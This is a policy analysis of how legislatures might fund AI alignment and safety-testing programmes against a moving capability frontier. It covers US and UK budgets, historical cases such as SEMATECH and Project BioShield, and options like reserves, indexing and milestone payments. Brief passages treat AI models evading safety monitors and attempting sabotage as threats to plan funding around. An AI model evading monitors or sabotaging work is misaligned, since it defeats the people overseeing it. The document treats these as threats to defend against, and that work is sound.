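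In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would give the centre a basis in law. It would authorise a flat $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to fiscal 2032. Obernolte called this "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, but withdrew it, saying it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required", as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire, because nobody yet knew the right number. At a hearing the next month, he still expected the centre to need "closer to $100 million a year".

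Transformer reports instead that a procedural rule stopped larger amendments before anyone formally introduced them. The rule bars such bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the appropriators, then $20 million. The ceiling and the missing estimate could both have played a part.

Testing should be easier to price than research. An official can estimate how many models will come out in a year, multiply by the cost of testing one, and add a margin for surprises. Yet the bill's sponsor, a computer engineer, could not choose between $20 million and $100 million for testing, so a figure for alignment research would be even less reliable.

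By early December 2026, Congress had not settled any of the proposed increases.

| Amount | What it is | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | Continues at the same rate under the stopgap law |
| Up to $15 million | House committee's proposal for fiscal 2027 | Not yet law |
| $20 million a year | Authorisation in Obernolte's bill | Approved in committee |
| $100 million a year | Obernolte's amendment | Withdrawn |

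The increase in the House proposal would come with extra work, because the House Appropriations Committee (2026) wants part of the $15 million to fund a grant programme on securing AI chips and verifying their location. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' bill summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole but no separate figure for the centre.

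The authorisation bill is also running out of time. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills the science committee approved had reached the House floor by mid-September, and that Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December. Any bill that has not passed lapses when a new Congress begins in January, and its sponsors would have to start again. Democrats will control both chambers of that Congress, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

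More money would not solve all the centre's problems. The Associated Press found that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, and Transformer reports that the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments in June. If Congress had judged the centre against the frontier in 2026, it would have needed to know whether a poor result came from a small budget or from decisions like these.

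### The Alignment Project's changing budget

Britain's Alignment Project depends less on a legislature's budget schedule because companies and charities pay for part of it. It began in July 2025 with £15 million, or about $20 million. For comparison, Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year.

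By February 2026 the fund had grown to over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI and contributions from Microsoft and others. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains that its grant paid for more of the proposals that reviewers had already vetted in the round then under way, so the money could reach researchers without another competition. The fund had grown by 80% in less than seven months, which would be very unusual for an American programme in the middle of a fiscal year.

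The growth did not lead to regular funding rounds. When the UK government announced the first grants in February, it expected a second round to open in the summer. The AI Security Institute has since told applicants on the project's website, without explaining the change, that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants.

British spending reviews set departments' budgets for several years at a time, but this programme was still unpredictable. Outsiders also could not tell from any published criterion why the plan had changed. Officials might have thought the first round was enough, preferred to wait for its results, or found a better use for the money. With a frontier-relative score, outsiders could at least have seen whether the problem was growing when the second round did not happen, though not whether holding one was a good idea.

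### What a missed target means for the budget

Suppose a programme costs $100 million a year and has to shorten the lag between the safety range and the frontier. At the annual review, the lag has grown from three months to five. Legislators could use this result to argue for three different decisions. One concludes that the problem is getting bigger and proposes $200 million. Another points out that the lag grew despite the $100 million and wants to halve the budget. A third thinks research will never catch up and wants to cancel the programme and spend the money on enforcing limits on AI development.

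A simple calculation shows why the result does so little to settle their disagreement. Say the legislators begin with a 50% chance that the research programme is sound. The frontier is moving so fast that a sound programme would miss the target 80% of the time, and an unsound one 95% of the time. After a miss, the chance that the programme is sound is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.95) ≈ 46%.

The chance that the programme is sound has barely moved from 50%, because sound and unsound programmes both usually miss the moving target. If the legislators also check a fixed research milestone, which a sound programme misses 20% of the time and an unsound one 80%, missing that milestone alone would lower the chance from 50% to 20%. A committee deciding whether to keep a research team therefore learns much more from the milestone than from the moving target. It also learns more from comparisons that separate failed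 research from movement in the frontier.

Even with better information, a legislature has no standard response to failure. The Department of Veterans Affairs' new health records system has slipped from 2028 to 2031, and in August 2026 the department raised the ceiling on its main contract from about $10 billion to nearly $27 billion. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Propose $10.4B for VA IT, EHR Modernization*, senators proposed increasing the programme's annual funding by $720 million to $4.12 billion, but withholding a quarter of the total until the department reported on costs, schedule and any harm to patients. In 1993, by contrast, Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas, after its estimated cost had more than doubled and the government had spent about $2 billion.

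The GPRA Modernization Act also allows for different responses to missed goals, from spending more on a programme to ending it. If the OMB finds that a programme has missed its goals for one year, the agency must write an improvement plan. After a second miss in a row, the agency must tell Congress what it will do, including any extra money it will put in. After a third, the OMB must send Congress its own recommendations, which can include cutting or ending the programme.

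This matters for the choice of formal goal, because a programme that starts far behind the frontier would keep failing a hybrid criterion and could be listed for possible termination. It would be safer to make research milestones the formal goal and publish the frontier-relative result beside them as an indicator. Officials might then announce that the programme met its goal in a year when frontier models moved further out of the safety range, so the agency should publish both results on the same page and say which one describes public safety.

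Legislators can also draw different conclusions when the target is met. One may decide that the research works and deserves more money, and another that the job is done.

### Why the criterion gives no price or end date

The criterion sets the level of safety the public wants, but whoever sets the budget also needs to know what that level costs. For example, a programme might have to keep the safety range three months behind a frontier that grows about tenfold a year, at a cost of $20 million in the first year. The table gives the cost of three years under different assumptions about how hard it is to extend the methods.

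| Assumption | First year | Second year | Third year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents do more of the research, and costs halve each year | $20 million | $10 million | $5 million | $35 million |
| Each doubling of the safety range costs the same | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million | $60 million |
| Costs rise in proportion to the length of the tasks | $20 million | $200 million | $2 billion | $2.2 billion |

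The criterion and the frontier are the same in every row, yet the highest total is more than 60 times the lowest. There is some evidence for both extremes. The AI agents that reduced alignment failures in small models cost about $4 an hour, a small fraction of what human researchers cost. But timing experts on long tasks means paying them for every hour, so tests based on tasks ten times as long cost about ten times as much. A real programme would do both kinds of work, and nobody knows in what proportion.

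The missing estimate makes ordinary financial controls hard to apply. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* requires agencies to notify the committee immediately of cost overruns above 10%. That rule works for a project with an agreed price, such as a telescope. If an alignment programme's costs rose in proportion to the frontier's time horizon, they would grow by 10% in about 15 days.

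Congress can still fund work that has no total price. Every year it chooses a sum for weather forecasting and medical research and sees how much that sum achieves. It could do the same for alignment, but the sum would then come from a political judgement, and the criterion could only show afterwards whether the sum had been enough.

An end date is just as hard to derive. Let L be the current lag in months, d_C the frontier's doubling time and d_S the safety range's doubling time. If both doubling times stay constant, the safety range catches up after

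T = L × d_S / (d_C − d_S) months,

provided that d_S is shorter than d_C. With a lag of six months and a frontier that doubles every 3.6 months, a safety range that doubled every 3 months would catch up in 30 months. If it doubled every 3.3 months, catching up would take 66 months, and at 3.6 months it would never happen. The frontier's pace matters as much. If the safety range doubled every 3 months but the frontier sped up to match it, the programme that had expected to catch up in 30 months would never do so.

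Catching up would not end the programme either, because the stopping condition suggested earlier requires five consecutive years in which every new frontier model stays within the safety range. With a December 2026 start, the earliest end date in these examples would be mid-2034 if the safety range doubled every 3 months and mid-2037 if it doubled every 3.3 months. A difference of about nine days in the doubling time would therefore move the end date by three years, and nobody has yet measured how fast the safety range is growing.

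## Funding arrangements that adjust when the frontier moves

A legislature can decide in advance how the budget should respond when the frontier moves, even if it can't know what meeting a moving target will cost. It could let an agency keep its money for several years, hold some back until a stated event, tie the budget to what AI companies spend, pay only for results, or make the programme expire unless legislators renew it. The United States has tried most of these for microchips, weapons and vaccines.

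### Three years of safety cases on a flat budget

Suppose AI companies produce four model generations a year, and a public programme pays for the tests, outside experts and supporting research behind each safety case. The first case costs $6 million and each later one costs 25% more than the one before. The table gives rounded costs in millions of dollars.

| | First case | Second case | Third case | Fourth case | Total |
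|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 6.0 | 7.5 | 9.4 | 11.7 | 34.6 |
| Year two | 14.6 | 18.3 | 22.9 | 28.6 | 84.5 |
| Year three | 35.8 | 44.7 | 55.9 | 69.8 | 206.2 |

If the legislature provided $34.6 million every year, the programme could pay for only two of the four cases in the second year and none in the third, when even the cheapest would cost more than the whole budget. The share of generations it covered would fall from 100% to 50% to zero without any budget cut.

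The 25% is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. At 10% per case, the second year would cost 46% more than the first instead of 144% more. If AI agents made each case cheaper than the last, a flat budget would be too big.

### SEMATECH's fixed budget

SEMATECH, a research consortium that 14 American chip and computer companies founded in 1987, also had a flat budget and a moving target. It was supposed to bring American chip manufacturing level with Japan's and then ahead, while the Japanese companies kept improving. Under the plan, the federal government would pay $100 million a year for five years and the members would match it.

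The GAO, Congress's audit office, reviewed the results in *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992). SEMATECH and its members generally considered world market share the best measure of competitiveness, and American chipmakers' share rose from 34.9% in 1990 to 36.5% in 1991. The consortium's technical test was to make chips with features 0.35 microns wide by the end of 1992 using only American equipment, and GAO thought it was on schedule. VLSI Research, a research firm, compared yields, the percentage of chips on a silicon wafer that pass the last electrical test before cutting.

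| | 1986 | 1987 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American yield | 60% | 60% | 84% |
| Japanese yield | 75% | 79% | 93% |
| Japan's lead, in percentage points | 15 | 19 | 9 |
| American failure rate divided by Japanese | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

The last two rows, calculated from the yields, show that Japan's lead in working chips shrank while the ratio of American to Japanese failures per hundred chips rose from 1.6 to 2.3. The lead in yield is the more useful figure for chipmaking, because a failed chip is only wasted material, but the ratio of failures would matter more for oversight of AI, where the failures do the harm.

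SEMATECH's spending for 1988 to 1992 totaled $990 million, counting the 1992 budget. By the end of 1991, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had contributed $370 million and the members $393 million. SEMATECH and several members said the spending would bring the American industry to parity in manufacturing equipment, but not to leadership.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement SEMATECH caused. VLSI Research credited it with narrowing the gap in yields, but GAO found it unclear how much of the change in market share was due to the consortium. AT&T, a member, warned that American chipmakers usually did well in recessions and lost share in recoveries. The most useful estimate came from another member, NCR, which reported that SEMATECH had brought new technology into its factories 9 to 12 months sooner. This is one company's judgement of its own investment, but it compares what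 happened with what would have happened without SEMATECH.

The flat budget soon came under strain. Equipping a factory for a new generation of memory chips cost $200 million in 1987–88 and $360 million in 1990–91, and Intel expected it to cost $1.5 billion by 1996–97. SEMATECH's managers proposed projects for the next five years that would cost more than $200 million a year, so the chief executive's office told them to cut the plans to that amount. DARPA meanwhile planned to cut the government's share to $80 million, and 10 of the 12 remaining members were unwilling to pay more.

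GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992) concluded that the original mission had overstated what the consortium could do in five years with $200 million a year, and that the government had no specific criteria for ending its support. But SEMATECH could redirect its money. It first planned to spend over 80% of its budget internally. A 1989 study found that members expected to buy less than 40% of their advanced equipment from American suppliers, so the consortium gave priority to strengthening those suppliers. By 1991, about 48% of the budget went to outside research.

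Like SEMATECH, alignment research pursues a target that others move, with companies and government sharing the cost. Its progress is harder to measure, because nobody can count aligned models the way a factory counts working chips. The partners' incentives also differ. The Japanese companies that moved SEMATECH's target were not members, but some of the AI companies that help pay for alignment research also advance the frontier, so their ordinary business makes the programme's target harder to reach.

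### Money for several years, and Project BioShield

The simplest change is to let an agency keep its money longer, so it doesn't have to rush to spend it before September or turn away a good proposal in October.

In the safety-case example, a legislature could provide three years' money at the start, $103.8 million in all. The programme could then pay for the first year's four cases and three of the second year's, leaving $13.3 million, which is too little for any of the remaining cases. If it instead received $34.6 million each year and could not carry money over, it would pay for six cases instead of seven. Making the money available for longer gives the agency more choice about when to spend it, but legislators must still guess the total before they know the costs.

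Project BioShield is the best-documented American attempt to fund research companies far in advance. It was meant to guarantee a market for medicines that have few commercial buyers because they treat the effects of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. In fiscal 2004 Congress appropriated $5.593 billion to last until fiscal 2013. The Congressional Research Service's 2014 review, *The Project BioShield Act*, reports that the health department committed about $3.3 billion of this, an average of $330 million a year instead of the expected $560 million.

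Later Congresses took back or redirected the other $2.291 billion, or 41%. Most of that money, about $1.8 billion, funded earlier work on the same problem, developing medicines that were not yet ready for a BioShield contract. Some was diverted to other purposes, including $137 million for pandemic influenza.

Congress therefore gave up less control than ten years of funding suggests. It no longer decided each year whether to provide the money, but it could still reverse its decision. That made the funding less secure for companies, some of which said that an advance fund helped them raise capital. The Congressional Research Service warned that the longer such a fund lasts, the more likely later Congresses are to use it for something else. An agency can also misuse money that stays available for years by leaving it unspent, since no deadline forces it to decide.

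Under BioShield, as in alignment research, opportunities to spend came unevenly. Several medicines might be ready for a contract one year and none the next. Stockpiled medicines also expire and need replacing, much as an accepted safety case lapses. But anthrax does not become more capable every few months, as frontier models do, and the government had a drug regulator that could judge whether a medicine worked. An alignment programme might have to spend its ten-year fund in three years, and would have no established regulator to approve what it bought.

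### A reserve that opens when the frontier moves

A legislature can also appropriate money that the agency may not spend until a stated event occurs. In the example, it could provide the usual $34.6 million for the second year and put another $50 million in reserve. An independent body would certify each new model generation, and the reserve would cover any safety case that the ordinary budget could not.

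The ordinary budget would pay for the second year's first two cases. The third would release $21.3 million from the reserve and the fourth $28.6 million, so the programme could cover all four with about $100,000 to spare. If only two generations arrived, the reserve would remain unspent. If six arrived, the programme would have to request another $80.5 million for the last two cases. Legislators would no longer decide when to spend the reserve, but they would know the most it could cost.

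BioShield's fund was partly a reserve of this kind, although the money became available only when the president approved it, and the department could commit no more than $3.4 billion in the first five years (*Project BioShield Funding*, a government web page).

Each contract also had to address a threat that the Department of Homeland Security had formally judged serious enough to affect national security.

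American weapons programmes come closer to having an automatic trigger. The Department of Defense's *Intelligence Support to the Adaptive Acquisition Framework (ISTAAF) Guidebook* (2021) describes critical intelligence parameters, which are thresholds at which a foreign system could make an American one less effective. For example, engineers might design an aircraft assuming that no enemy radar can detect it from more than 50 kilometres away. If an adversary builds a radar with a longer range, it breaches the parameter, and the Pentagon may change the requirements, upgrade the aircraft or start a new programme.

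The Department of Defense's *Acquisition Intelligence* (2020) sets the goal of forecasting how threats will grow and funding upgrades before a breach occurs. If a breach occurs anyway, the programme manager must convene a board to discuss what to do. The rule does not guarantee any funding, so Congress keeps its control over spending.

An alignment programme could copy this by listing the capabilities that would defeat its current methods, such as a model's ability to evade the best available monitor in more than 1% of attempts. Like the weapons thresholds, these would depend on what someone else's system can do to one's own. But weapons planners have to consider threats at least ten years after a system enters service, and nobody can forecast the AI frontier that far ahead. AI capabilities can be easier to measure, though, because a company can let testers examine its models, whereas an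 adversary hides its radar.

A trigger also depends on somebody measuring the threat in time. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2019) found that threat assessments were reaching the Missile Defense Agency late, partly because a surge in foreign missile activity had overloaded the analysts. An AI testing office could have the same problem, since a burst of new models would add to its workload just when the programme needed its results. The ordinary budget should therefore pay for spare testing staff, because otherwise the office might need money from the reserve to run the tests that release it. Those staff also need training. GAO's *Defense Intelligence* (2016) found that the Air Force required special training for people who supply intelligence to weapons programmes, the Army offered it but did not require it, and the Navy had no formal training.

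The obvious way to abuse a funding trigger is to redefine it. The Nunn-McCurdy Act makes the Pentagon report weapons programmes whose costs grow past set limits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, the Pentagon could avoid a breach by giving a programme a new baseline, until Congress added the original estimate as a second baseline in the fiscal 2006 defence law. An alignment programme has the opposite temptation, to open its reserve by counting a minor update as a new model generation. Whoever receives the money should not certify that the trigger has been met, and the original margin between generations should still apply when testers rebase the capability scale.

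### A share of frontier spending

An indexed budget rises and falls with an outside quantity, such as AI companies' spending on research. The legislature chooses a share once, and the index then determines the amount.

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues made the best-known proposal for a fixed share in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), published in *Science* in May 2024. They called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. For comparison, they cited an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety. Their list of research needs is much broader than alignment and includes reducing bias and defending against cyberattacks and biological risks.

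The one-third rule would follow the frontier fairly well for a company, because safety spending would grow with the company's other research. For a government, it might not follow the frontier at all. A government that spends $300 million a year on AI research would owe $100 million to safety, even if the companies doubled their spending. To keep up, a public programme has to index its budget to the companies' spending.

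Later proposals concern computing power instead of money. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project for companies to devote minimum shares of their computing power to customers and to transparent safety research. With a constant share, safety research gets more computing power as the company's total grows. In Gan's main scenario, a company gives 5% of its computing power to safety, and that amount doubles in six months because the total does. OpenAI's pledge to its superalignment team covered only computing power it already had, so even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the share for safety would have shrunk as the company acquired more chips.

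Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled where a company should get extra computing power for safety research. Taking it from capability research slows the frontier, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models. Taking it from customers leaves the frontier's pace unchanged. Two results are relevant to indexing. Committing to a constant share before anyone knew how well safety research worked had little downside in the model, unless the safety work also advanced capability. When the computing power came from customers, concentrating safety work early was better, because knowledge gained early reduces the danger from every later model.

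In the scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe, early safety work cut the chance to 51%. These figures follow from assumed risks, so a legislature can't use them to choose a funding share. The advice to start early is more useful, but indexing works against it by providing the most money after the frontier has already moved.

In the safety-case example, suppose the public programme's budget is set at 0.1% of frontier companies' research spending, which is $34.6 billion in the first year. If that spending doubles in the second year, the budget doubles to $69.2 million and pays for three of the four cases. Research spending would have to grow 2.44-fold for the budget to cover all four. If the official figures arrived a year late, the second-year budget would still be $34.6 million, the same as without indexing.

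Indexing gives up more control than the other options, because company boards would in effect set a public budget. A minimum and maximum budget would limit this. The easiest way to abuse indexing is to relabel research. Gan notes that safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research, so a company that owed a third of its budget to safety could reclassify existing work as safety research. If companies had to pay the public programme's share themselves, they would also have a reason to report research as something else.

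### Payment on milestones

A government can promise a sum for a result and pay when somebody achieves it. Bengio and colleagues suggest prizes and advance market commitments (promises to buy a product that does not exist yet). The funder needs to know what the result is worth, but doesn't have to estimate the cost of the work.

BioShield contracts combined the two approaches. A company could receive up to half the contract's value for reaching milestones during development, and the rest depended on delivery. The first contract, in November 2004, promised VaxGen $879 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine within three years. VaxGen missed a milestone, and the health department cancelled the contract in December 2006. The company kept only about $2 million, for security improvements the department had required. The public lost very little money, but it had waited two years for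 a vaccine that VaxGen did not deliver.

Alignment research would need a rule for what happens when the frontier moves before delivery. Suppose a team has 18 months to build a monitor that catches 99% of sabotage attempts. If the contract names a current model, the team knows what it has to do, but the monitor may be obsolete on delivery. If the contract requires success on whichever model is at the frontier on delivery, that model's time horizon could be 32 times as long as the current model's if progress continues at its current pace. A large company might accept that risk for a high enough price, but a university group with monthly salaries to pay probably could not. A reasonable compromise would be to pay most of the sum for success on the named model and a bonus for success on the newest one.

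Legislators choose which result to pay for and how much to pay, but they then have to keep the money available, because breaking one such promise would make the next less credible. A team can satisfy the wording of a milestone without solving the problem behind it, and an agency that doesn't want to announce a failure can quietly make the test easier. The panel that judges a milestone should therefore be independent of both the team and the agency.

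### Scheduled re-authorisation

The last option is to make the law that sets up the programme expire on a fixed date. Legislators give up no control under this arrangement. They must then decide whether to renew the law, and can change its terms at the same time, including any success criteria that no longer work.

When Congress renewed BioShield in 2013, it authorised up to $2.8 billion for five more years. It let the department sign contracts ten years before delivery instead of eight, and move up to $1.4 billion into earlier development without asking Congress each time. It also required a new five-year budget plan every year. For the first year, however, Congress appropriated $255 million, less than half the annual average it had authorised.

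Five years between renewals is too long for a programme that follows the AI frontier. At the current doubling time, the frontier would grow about 100,000-fold in that period. Renewing every two years would give each new Congress a chance to revise the terms. The main danger is that opponents can end an expiring programme by doing nothing. The law should therefore let existing grants run to their end and keep the testing office open for a year after the programme expires.

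### The options applied to the same bill

The next table compares four funding arrangements when the second year brings two, four or six model generations. The final column assumes four generations in each of the second and third years. The index assumes that company spending doubles every year.

| Arrangement | Two generations | Four generations | Six generations | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
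| $34.6 million a year, with no carry-over | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| $103.8 million for three years | 2 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| $34.6 million a year and a single $50 million reserve | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.1% of company spending | 2 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 4 |

The index does best in the third year because it is the only arrangement that keeps growing without another vote. It also wastes the most when the frontier slows down but companies keep spending. If two generations were released in the second year, it would provide $36 million more than the safety cases cost.

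For a first programme, a capped reserve on top of a two-year budget looks like the best choice. It responds to new models instead of company spending, and legislators know the maximum cost. Individual research teams could still work towards milestones. The reserve in the example would be empty after the second year, and paying for all four of the third year's cases would require a new reserve of about $172 million. Legislators would have to vote on the new reserve, but by then they would know the actual costs of eight safety cases.
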